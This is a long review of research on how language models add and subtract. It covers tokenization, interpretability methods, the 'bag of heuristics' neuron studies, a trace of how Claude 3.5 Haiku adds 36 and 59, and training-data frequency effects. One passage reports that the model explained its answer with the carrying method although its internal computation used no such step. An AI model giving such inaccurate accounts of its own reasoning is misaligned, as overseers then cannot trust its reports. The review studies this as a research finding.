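# Lookup and computation in language-model arithmetic: the roles of operand frequency and carries

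## How addition works and how researchers look inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next from a very large body of text. Such models can add, although nobody builds a calculator into them. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers, none with a carry. It answered all of them correctly without writing out any steps. Researchers dispute whether a model that does this looks the sums up or computes them. Much of the dispute concerns details of column addition and experiments that intervene inside the network.

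### Column addition

Addition on paper runs through the columns from right to left. Let x and y be the two digits in a column and c the carry that arrives from the column to its right (0 for the units column, which has no column to its right). Then:

result digit = (x + y + c) mod 10

outgoing carry = 1 if x + y + c is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. With two operands (the numbers to be added), the largest possible total in any column is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry never exceeds 1.

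In 347 + 231, from right to left, the columns total 8, 7 and 5. No column reaches 10, so nothing is carried, and the result is 578. In 347 + 415, the units total 12, so we write 2 and carry 1 to the tens. The tens then total 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, the hundreds total 7, and the result is 762.

Whether a column carries can depend on whether it receives a carry from the column to its right. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less (one pair adds up to 0, two add up to 1, and so on to the nine that add up to 8). These pairs never carry, because an incoming carry raises their sum to 9 at most. Replacing each digit d with 9 − d turns them into the 45 pairs that add up to 10 or more, which always carry. The remaining ten pairs, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, add up to exactly 9. A column with one of these pairs is called a nine column, and it carries exactly when it receives a carry.

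Nine columns, those whose digits sum to 9, make addition hard to do one column at a time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* with 13337 + 16662 and 13337 + 16663. In the first sum, the four rightmost columns are all nine columns and no carry starts, so the result is 29999. In the second, the units total 10, and the carry passes through three nine columns to the leading digit. The result is 30000, which differs from 29999 in every position. A carry followed by one or more nine columns that pass it on is called a carry chain.

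With random digits, about one column in ten is a nine column. The chance of at least one to the left of the units column is roughly 19% for three-digit operands, 61% for ten digits and 86% for twenty. Long chains are still rare, because each additional link makes a chain ten times less likely. A model that can't handle them could still score well on a random test set.

A person adding by hand writes the units digit first, so they know each carry by the time they need it. A language model writes from left to right, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written any digits to the right of that column. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 rather than 3 because the units digits add up to 12, which produces a carry, and the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry continues into the hundreds column. Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the digits in the next column to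 the right add up to less than 9, there is no carry; if they add up to more than 9, there is a carry; if they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the columns further right. The nearest column to the right whose digits don't add up to 9 therefore determines the carry, and in the worst case this is the units column.

### How a model receives numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Model families differ in how they split numbers. According to the survey by Singh and Strouse (2024), *Tokenization counts*, GPT-3's tokenizer merged character sequences that are common in text, so 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama split every number into single digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits.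 Newer models still differ. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the Qwen models as using single digits, and newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models as using tokens of up to three digits.

How a model splits numbers into tokens changes the task. For Llama 3, "347 + 231 =" is four tokens and the answer, 578, is one token, so the model has to compute every digit and carry in one step. For Google's Gemma 2, the same text is eight tokens and the next token holds only the first digit, 5, so the model can leave the other digits for later steps. Writing the answer from left to right is therefore a problem for single-digit models on every sum with a carry, and for three-digit models only on numbers longer than three digits, which they write in chunks.

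The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0. *IGC* (2025) reports the same splitting in Llama 3.1 8B. The place value of a digit in a given group therefore depends on the length of the number. Adding 3529456 (352, 945, 6) to 8302080 gives 11831536 (118, 315, 36), whose groups no longer line up with those of the operands. When Singh and Strouse inserted commas to force grouping from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from the grouping rather than the familiarity of the format. With grouping from the left, accuracy fell to 8.25% when the answer was longer than both operands. This happens only when there is a carry out of the leading column, so researchers who did not control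 for tokenization could easily attribute the errors to the carry.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are all transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a running representation that the literature calls the residual stream. It begins as a description of the token alone. The network then works through a stack of layers (32 of them in Mistral-7B), and each layer adds two contributions:

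new representation = old representation + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has multiple attention heads (32 in Mistral-7B). At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position. Heads can't use information from later positions, so in "347 + 231 =" no information about 231 reaches the position of 347.

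The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the running representation. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the representation. After the top layer, the model turns the representation at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. In single-pass addition, the model must produce its answer without writing intermediate steps.

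### Probing, patching and ablation

Researchers probe a model by recording its internal representation on many prompts and training a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some quantity from it. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) trained probes on 4,500 three-digit additions and tested them on 500 more, using representations recorded just before the model wrote the hundreds digit. In Llama 3, which has to produce all three digits at once, the probes recovered all three with high accuracy. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes got the units digit right less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

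A successful probe shows that information is present in readable form, but not that the model uses it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives an example from an arithmetic circuit, the subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on an arithmetic task. The analysis used the logit lens, a method related to probing that converts an intermediate result into token scores using the model's own final step. The MLP in layer 31 gave the strongest signal for the correct answer of any MLP, yet the circuit did not need it. Removing the late attention head with the strongest signal also left accuracy at 100%. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

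Activation patching tests whether a component causally affects a model's output. The researcher records the component's activity on one prompt, then substitutes it for the component's activity on another. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues used 347 + 231 as the base prompt and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source. They took MLP neurons that seemed to handle the units digit and replaced their activity in the base run with their activity from the source run. The output changed from 578 to 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of the base answer and the units digit of the source answer. Across 200 such pairs, the swap changed Llama 3 8B's answer to exactly the intended number 51% of the time.

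Activation patching tests different things depending on which run supplies the activity, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. Copying activity from a run that produces the right answer into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components can deliver the answer alone, disrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests only for necessity will conclude that neither matters. A test for sufficiency misses both components when the model needs them together, because restoring only one does nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the transplanted activity may not fit its new context, and that the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over many components. It recommends combining patching with ablation and with control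 patches of unrelated states.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the resulting loss in performance. Wang and colleagues zeroed the weights that two attention heads in Gemma-7B gave to the digits of the column where the carry started. Accuracy on additions with a single carry and no chain fell from 99.3% to 1.5%, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left it at 96.8%. The comparison with random heads is important because damage almost anywhere in a network can hurt performance. Researchers disagree about how to remove a contribution. Some set it to zero, and some replace it with its average over many prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that others object to both methods because they put the model in states it would never reach by itself. Like patching, ablation can miss a component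 that has a backup. It can show that a component matters, but not what the component does.

Researchers also check a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) replaced everything outside their circuit for Llama 3 8B with averages and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness across the four basic operations, where 0 is the score with every component averaged out and 1 is the score of the intact model. Faithfulness uses the correct answer's logit relative to the highest logit as a stand-in for accuracy. The researchers measured it only on prompts that the model already answered correctly, so the score reveals little about how the model makes errors.

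### Where the answer appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to trace how information travels through a model during arithmetic. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They took pairs of questions with the same operation but different operands, patched one attention or MLP block at one position at a time, and measured how far the probabilities moved from one result to the other. The probabilities moved most when they patched the first MLP at the operand positions, the attention blocks at the last position in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last position around layer 20.

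A large effect at the last position could mean that a block carries either the operands or the result. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of problems that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Only blocks that carry the operands should still have an effect in this test. The attention blocks still had one, but the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from last-position MLPs in the upper half of the network fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA tuned for arithmetic showed the same drop. So attention brings the operands to the last position, and later MLPs write the result there.

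This is among the best-supported findings in the area. Nikankin and colleagues found the same arrangement in Llama 3 8B, where a few attention heads each copy information from one position to the last, and they could decode the answer there with probes from layer 16 onward. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) suppressed input-specific computation in the early layers, let information reach the last token only in a few middle layers, and forced all remaining computation to happen at that token. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of mental-arithmetic tasks.

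Models that are better at arithmetic also seem to show this division of labour more clearly. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found it in GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds well, but not in GPT-2 XL, which does not. When Stolfo and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on three-operand problems that it had been failing, the late MLPs' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

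These results don't show how the MLPs arrive at the result of an addition. A store of memorized sums in the later layers would produce the same map as a procedure for adding. Stolfo and colleagues found that factual questions behave differently. When GPT-J names the country a city belongs to, the late MLPs' share is only 4.2%, and the main effect is in early layers at the name of the city. This difference could arise even if arithmetic is also recall, because a model can fetch a country from the city's name alone but could not look up a sum until both numbers had reached the same position.

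## What separates looking up a sum from computing it

A person who adds 347 and 415 on paper computes the sum, but recalls that 7 and 5 make 12. Computing a sum can therefore include looking something up. We need definitions that distinguish the two before we can ask whether a language model computes a sum or looks it up.

### Lookup, heuristics and computation

A mechanism answers by lookup when it uses a stored link between particular inputs and their answer. For example, a model that has stored "36 + 59 → 95" can use that link to answer 36 + 59, but not any other sum.

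A heuristic is a stored rule that covers a class of inputs and narrows down the answer without fully determining it. "Two even numbers have an even sum" is a heuristic. So is a rule that applies to certain subtractions and places their results between 150 and 180.

Computation produces an answer by working out intermediate quantities, using steps that also apply to new inputs. In column addition, these quantities are the column totals and the carries.

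Whether a mechanism counts as lookup depends on how much of the problem one treats as a single input. A table with an entry for every ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 999 needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries, or about half that if 347 + 415 and 415 + 347 share an entry. A table of digit pairs needs only 100 entries, and column addition uses it once per column. For 347 + 415, it looks up 7 + 5 = 12, 4 + 1 = 5 and 3 + 4 = 7, then carries the 1 from 12 into the tens column to get 762.

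Each arrow is a lookup, but the procedure as a whole is computation. It also works for numbers of any length with the same 100 entries, whereas a table of whole problems with n-digit operands needs 10²ⁿ. At five digits that is ten billion entries, more than Llama 3 8B has parameters. The size argument is much weaker at three digits, because a million entries might well fit. It would be harder to explain how the model got them, since it would have had to see most of those sums in training.

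The same stored link can also be a lookup for one question and a heuristic for another. "6 and 9 give a 5" determines the last digit of 36 + 59, but it only narrows the whole sum to numbers that end in 5. The link applies to 10,000 of the million pairs, while an entry in the large table applies to only one. Saying that a model "looks sums up" is therefore informative only if one also says which table it uses.

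### Signs that could tell them apart

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question. The table sets out what one would expect from a pure case of each mechanism.

| Sign | Whole-problem lookup | Heuristics | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on exposure | Accuracy follows how often the exact problem appeared in training | Accuracy depends on how well training supported each rule, not on the exact problem | Little dependence once the digit table and the carry rule are in place |
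| Pattern of errors | Arbitrary or familiar answers where an entry is missing | Answers that fit some of the rules and break others | Single wrong digits and missed carries |
| Reach to unseen pairs | None | Good within the range that the rules cover | Good for any pair, at any length |
| Intermediate quantities that the model uses | None | Rough sizes, remainders, last digits | Column totals and carries |

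A real model may combine the three mechanisms, and some of the signs that distinguish them are hard to interpret, exposure most of all. Researchers usually measure how often a number occurs, not how often a whole problem does, and report the performance gap between problems with frequent and infrequent terms. But a rare number could cause errors under any of the three mechanisms if the model represents it poorly.

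Generalization to unseen pairs is easiest to test in a model trained from scratch, because the researcher chooses its training data. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) generated all 16,384 pairs of seven-digit binary numbers and trained a 701,000-parameter transformer on three quarters of them, keeping 4,096 pairs for testing. A table of whole problems built from the training set has no entry for a test pair, so success on the test pairs rules out that kind of lookup. For comparison with pure lookup, they also trained the network on the same inputs with random strings as the answers, which it could learn only by memorizing each one. Like most tests of this kind, the test on unseen pairs can't rule out a smaller table of digit combinations, because every combination of individual digits in the test pairs also appears in the training pairs.

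### The search for memorized problems in GPT-3's training data

Nobody chooses the sums in a large commercial model's training text, but its developer can search the text for them. Brown and colleagues (2020) ran such a search for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested the model on 2,000 random problems for each of ten arithmetic tasks. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 100% of the two-digit additions, 80.2% of the three-digit additions and 94.2% of the three-digit subtractions.

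The researchers then searched the training data for the three-digit problems, written either as "347 + 415 =" or as "347 plus 415", with the corresponding forms for subtraction. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions (0.8%) and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions (0.1%). Even if GPT-3 had memorized all 17 additions, that would leave nearly 1,590 of its roughly 1,600 correct answers unexplained.

The search was narrow and could not find 415 + 347, a sum typed without spaces, a printed addition table or the totals on an invoice. But for whole-problem lookup to account for GPT-3's accuracy, the true number of matches would have to be almost a hundred times the number found for addition, and nearly a thousand times for subtraction. GPT-3 was also better at subtraction than at addition, although the search found fewer subtractions, and whole-problem lookup predicts the opposite. This seems like good evidence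 that GPT-3 did not answer most three-digit problems from a table of whole problems, but it is not evidence against heuristics or a table of digit pairs.

Brown and colleagues also argued from GPT-3's errors. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and they took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation rather than reading from a table. This evidence is weaker than the search, because a mechanism with no carrying step can make the same mistakes, as 36 + 59 illustrates below.

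GPT-3's accuracy on longer numbers also fits column addition poorly, falling to 25–26% at four digits and 9–10% at five. If GPT-3 had applied one procedure to every column, with the same independent chance of error in each, its 80.2% on three-digit additions would imply about 93% per column and about 69% on five digits. GPT-3's irregular tokenization may explain some of the shortfall.

Others drew the opposite conclusion about the same model. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), which mostly concerns smaller models, reports a few trials with GPT-3. GPT-3 correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with a row of nines, but it also gave a row of nines for 12345678 + 8765432, where the correct answer is 21111110. The researchers guessed that GPT-3 could not calculate and remembered examples instead, since the first sum, like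 sums of small numbers, probably appears online many times and the second does not.

Recall is a plausible explanation for the eight-digit sum, but this is one example, and GPT-3 may have misread a long string of digits as the more familiar one. Extending that explanation to small numbers conflicts with the search, which found less than 1% of the three-digit additions. Both findings could hold if GPT-3 recalled a few famous sums and answered ordinary three-digit problems in some other way.

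### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, so later studies looked for intermediate quantities inside the network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes "36+59=". They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then mapped which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. To find what a feature responds to, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

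Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two main routes in parallel. The first estimates the size of the sum. Features for operands near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates another for "the sum is near 92". The second route finds the last digit. Features for an operand ending in 6 and an operand ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together the two routes activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

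The combination works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. Once the last digit is known, any estimate off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right number.

The traced route has no step that corresponds to carrying. In column addition, 6 + 9 gives 15, and the 1 goes to the tens column to make 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Here, the last-digit table supplies only the 5, and the tens digit comes from the estimate. If the estimate had been 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, the same answer someone would get by forgetting to carry. Missed carries in GPT-3's answers are therefore weak evidence that it was adding column by column.

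The researchers tested the account by intervening on the model. When they pushed the feature for "ends in 6" to the negative of its normal activity, the last-digit route shut down, but the estimate remained mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the original tens digit but the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Doing the same to "ends in 9" produced 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the match in the first case may be partly luck. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit route. These results support the claim that the model uses two separable routes, but they are weaker evidence about the exact content of each feature. The substitute network is also imperfect, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 22% in its largest version for this model.

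There is a mathematical reason to expect a step that stores pairs. Consider a unit that adds a contribution from each operand and becomes active when the total is above zero. Write its total for operands x and y as

f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) + b

where g and h are the contributions and b is a constant. Then, whatever g and h are,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. A unit that detects "the sum is 5" must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, and the unit will also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No unit of this kind can detect a sum in one step. The network can get around this with units for particular pairs, or pairs of ranges, whose activity it then pools into a unit for the sum. The small table may therefore be a consequence of how such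 networks are built, and finding one does not show that the model is merely remembering.

The feature for endings 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period had started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so it ended at minute 45. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it was active after volume number 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995, the year the model was about to write. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

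In other problems, the model uses a sum without writing it. For "(4 + 5) * 3", it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the output 9 by default, but when the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also contribute to the steps that lead to 27.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the features active while it produced the answer were the same as before and showed no sign of that method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it looks sums up, carries or does something else.

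By the definitions above, the last-digit route contains a lookup in the 100-entry table, and the size route consists of heuristics. The whole process is computation because it has intermediate quantities, interventions on them change the answer roughly as expected, and the same parts are used for problems that hardly resemble one another. The case for computation is weakest on whether the model can add pairs it hasn't seen, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and a model trained on much of the internet may well have seen them all. The journal citation strengthens the case. The model may have seen this particular citation, but it seems unlikely that it stored a separate link for each volume of each journal.

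### The bag of heuristics

Before the Anthropic study, Nikankin and colleagues had found something similar at the level of single neurons. They studied four models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mostly with operands up to 300, and concluded that the models use what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

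The circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 contained whole MLPs, but most of their neurons were unnecessary. From layer 16 of Llama 3 8B onward, where the answer becomes readable, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high, or about 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for an operation were specific to it.

For each of these neurons, the researchers plotted activity against the two operands and looked for regularities. They defined five types of heuristic:

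- range: an operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180
- modulo: an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5
- pattern: an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens
- identical operands: both numbers are the same, which in subtraction favours the answer 0
- multi-result: in division only, the answer is one of two to four particular numbers

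Some neurons are direct heuristics, which respond to a combination of both operands and raise the logits of answers that fit. Others are indirect heuristics, which respond to one operand and seem to pass on information that later layers use.

The researchers' running example is 226 − 68 = 158. The first MLP adds numerical properties to each operand at its own position. One of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Attention heads copy the two operands and the minus sign to the equals sign. There, a neuron in layer 24 activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that interval.

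That neuron leaves 31 candidates. Suppose a second neuron boosts results that end in 8, which in this interval leaves 158, 168 and 178. Suppose a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 3. Of those three, only 158 does. (The second and third neurons are illustrative, but the researchers found neurons of both types.) Each neuron adds a little to the logits of the numbers that fit its rule, rather than eliminating candidates one by one, and 158 comes out highest because it is the only number that fits all three rules.

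#### How well the heuristics explain the answers

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one type. To test a neuron against a rule that covers k problems, it took the k problems on which the neuron was most active and accepted the neuron if at least 60% of them fitted the rule. For direct heuristics, it weighted activity by how much the neuron promoted the right answer. This test is lenient for broad rules. "The first operand is even" covers about half of all problems, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50%. The procedure also tried many rules on each neuron. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and they acknowledge that the types reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise. The 91% is best read as describing the neurons, while the ablations test whether that description matters.

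In one ablation, the researchers switched off every neuron of a given heuristic and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic with accuracy on 100 that don't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. The researchers say it did not fall further because some neurons stay inactive on problems their heuristic should cover, and because several heuristics support each answer, so the rest can make up for a missing one.

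In a second ablation, the researchers worked out which heuristics a single problem should involve and switched off the neurons that best matched them. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. The result held in all four models and was clearest in the two Llama models. This ablation is better evidence than the first because the researchers predicted which neurons a problem needs from only its operands and correct result.

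Nikankin and colleagues' account of the model's failures is less convincing. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of these additions and 96% of the subtractions right. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of them is not the cause. The neurons did add slightly less to the correct answer's logit on the wrong ones. But a model errs exactly when some other answer has a higher logit, so a lower contribution to the right answer is close to a restatement of the error. The comparison also doesn't separate problems with carries from problems without them.

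The researchers also asked whether the heuristics replace an earlier mechanism during training. They examined published versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at each stage those that lasted to the end of training made up on average 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of another mechanism that could take over. However, even when fully trained, Pythia-6.9B solves only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, and a model that learns to add reliably could develop differently.

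#### Lookup, computation or neither

The layer-24 neuron's rule covers 4,216 different subtractions with operands from 0 to 300, so the bag of heuristics is not whole-problem lookup. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between an algorithm and memorization, because each neuron acts as a memorized rule and the model succeeds by adding up many of them.

However, the word "memorized" may suggest too much. A neuron can respond to "the result lies between 150 and 180" only if the network has already subtracted the operands, at least approximately. A neuron that detects the result's remainder after division by some number needs a subtraction that is exact modulo that number. The study shows that such neurons exist and that the answer depends on them. It shows much less about how the network derives properties of the result from properties of the operands, which is the step where the model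 would have to look something up or compute it. Other researchers describe this step with periodic, or Fourier, representations of numbers.

By the definitions used here, the model therefore computes the answer to 226 − 68 using heuristics, because it goes through intermediate quantities that are causally necessary. It is less certain how widely this method applies. Each rule covers pairs that the model may never have seen, but only within the numbers for which it has rules, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length. The study tested the models only on results of at most three digits. The researchers also note that all four models have tokens for multi-digit numbers, and that models which read single digits might work differently.

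Later work shows that the rules do not depend on how the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama 3 models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, on the same calculations written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They ranked the neurons by importance separately for each format. The three lists overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and overlapped less as less important neurons were included, so the formats seem to share a small core of neurons.

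Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from a separate circuit for each format. The overlap in neurons between formats supports this conclusion better than the copying does, because in Llama 3 8B they copied activity from layer 16 onward, where a probe can already read the answer. They may therefore have copied a finished answer into the failed run.

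Either way, the finding counts against recall of a string such as "226 - 68 =". A model that stored only that string would be unlikely to use the same neurons for a word problem about 226 apples. The finding doesn't rule out a table indexed by the numbers themselves, because the model could use such a table for any format once attention had brought the operands together.

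## How accuracy depends on how often a number appears in training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* that GPT-J did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that appear more often in its training text. For example, it was over 20 percentage points better at multiplying 24 by other numbers than at multiplying 23, which appears less often. A model that adds or multiplies by a general procedure should handle rare and common numbers about equally well.

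GPT-J, released in 2021, got most products of two small numbers wrong. Newer models get almost all short sums right, so these results are partly out of date, and researchers would have to change the test to learn anything from it about a newer model's addition.

### The three counts

Razeghi and colleagues used GPT-J and two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B. The research group EleutherAI released all three, along with their training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Razeghi's team could therefore count how often each number appears in the training text, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-3.

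For a problem such as 23 × 18 = 414, they used three counts:

- how often the first operand, 23, occurs
- how often both operands, 23 and 18, occur within five words of each other
- how often the first operand and the answer, 23 and 414, occur within five words of each other

The count of a single operand is not specific to any one problem. If accuracy correlates with that count, the model handles some numbers better than others, on average across the numbers it multiplies them by. The count of both operands together is specific to a pair, but it includes text where the numbers aren't being multiplied, since 23 and 18 also appear together in dates, scores and lists.

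The count of how often an operand and the answer appear together comes closest to measuring exposure to the problem itself. In multiplication, if one operand is 23 and the answer is 414, the other operand must be 18, so each such pair corresponds to exactly one problem, except for products with 0. The measure is still indirect, because 23 and 414 can appear near each other for reasons unrelated to multiplication.

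Even the rarest operands occur millions of times in the Pile. The researchers took their operands from its 200 most frequent numbers because they expected the models to represent these reliably.

### The performance gap

To summarise how accuracy varies with frequency, the researchers defined the performance gap:

Δ(Ω) = Acc(Ω>90%) − Acc(Ω<10%)

Ω is a list of items, each with its frequency and the model's accuracy on it. Ω>90% is the most frequent tenth of the list, Ω<10% is the least frequent tenth, and Acc is the average accuracy. For the first count, an item is a number such as 23, and its accuracy is the average over all problems that start with 23. For the other two counts, an item is a pair of numbers.

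The preprint's 5,000 problems pair a first operand below 100 with a second operand from 1 to 50. The gap for the first operand compares the ten most frequent numbers with the ten least frequent, using 500 problems for each group. The prompts had the form "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:", preceded by 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples. The researchers averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

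The model's overall accuracy limits how large the gap can be. Suppose a model solves a fraction *a* of all problems. Even if every correct answer falls in the most frequent tenth, accuracy there is at most 10*a*. Even if every error falls in the least frequent tenth, the error rate there is at most 10(1 − *a*). The gap can't exceed either number, so

Δ ≤ 10 × min(*a*, 1 − *a*)

and of course it can't exceed 100 points. Between 10% and 90% accuracy, the formula imposes no limit beyond that. Outside this range, a small gap may only mean that the model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. Without examples, for instance, GPT-J solved 1.6% of the additions, so its gap could not have been larger than 16 points. It was 8.4 for the first operand.

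### Results for multiplication and addition

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved 35.9% of the multiplications in the preprint. The gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenths of problems was 77.6 points when ranked by the frequency of the first operand, 79.3 by that of both operands together, and 89.9 by that of the first operand and the answer together. The last gap means that GPT-J solved at least 89.9% of the problems in the most frequent tenth and at most 10.1% in the least frequent.

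GPT-J was much better at addition than at multiplication, with 88.2% accuracy, and the gaps between more and less frequent numbers were smaller, at 16.8, 21.7 and 21.9 points. Its addition accuracy was low enough that the gaps could have been as large as in multiplication, so the frequency effect was still present but much weaker. Most of its addition answers were right even for the less frequent numbers.

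Razeghi and colleagues concluded that a model's arithmetic scores are hard to interpret without its training data. They also objected to the search of GPT-3's training text for exact problems, because accuracy can vary with how often a single number appears, which such a search would not detect. They did not claim that frequency causes the differences in accuracy, and frequent numbers differ from infrequent ones in other ways, such as being smaller or rounder.

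#### The published version

Later in 2022, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues published a revised version of the study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. People cite the two versions interchangeably, but their numbers differ. In the published version, both operands run over all numbers below 100, giving 10,000 problems. The gap for one operand now covers problems that contain the number in either place. To split the Pile into words before counting, the researchers used a modified version of a standard language-processing tool instead of splitting at spaces.

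| GPT-J, version | Examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap, one operand | Gap, both operands | Gap, operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, preprint | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication, published | 2 | 25.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Addition, preprint | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition, published | 2 | 80.6 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 44.5 |
| Addition, preprint | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
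| Addition, published | 16 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 24.8 | 22.4 |

The multiplication results look much the same in both versions. For addition with two examples in the prompt, the gap for operand and answer is 21.9 points in the preprint and 44.5 in the published version. As the prompt gets longer, the gap rises to 31.0 in the preprint but falls to 22.4 in the published version.

Both versions report that the gap tends to grow with more examples, and present this as evidence that the examples steer the model towards patterns in its training text. But the addition gap in the published version shrinks with more examples, and the multiplication gap stops growing after two examples in both versions. The addition gap seems real, but its size and trend depend on the set-up.

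The published version also tests the role of memorization. The researchers removed problems on which GPT-J's average accuracy was above 85%, treating them as probably memorized. Accuracy on the remaining problems still rose with frequency, both for single operands and for pairs, so memorized problems can't explain the whole effect.

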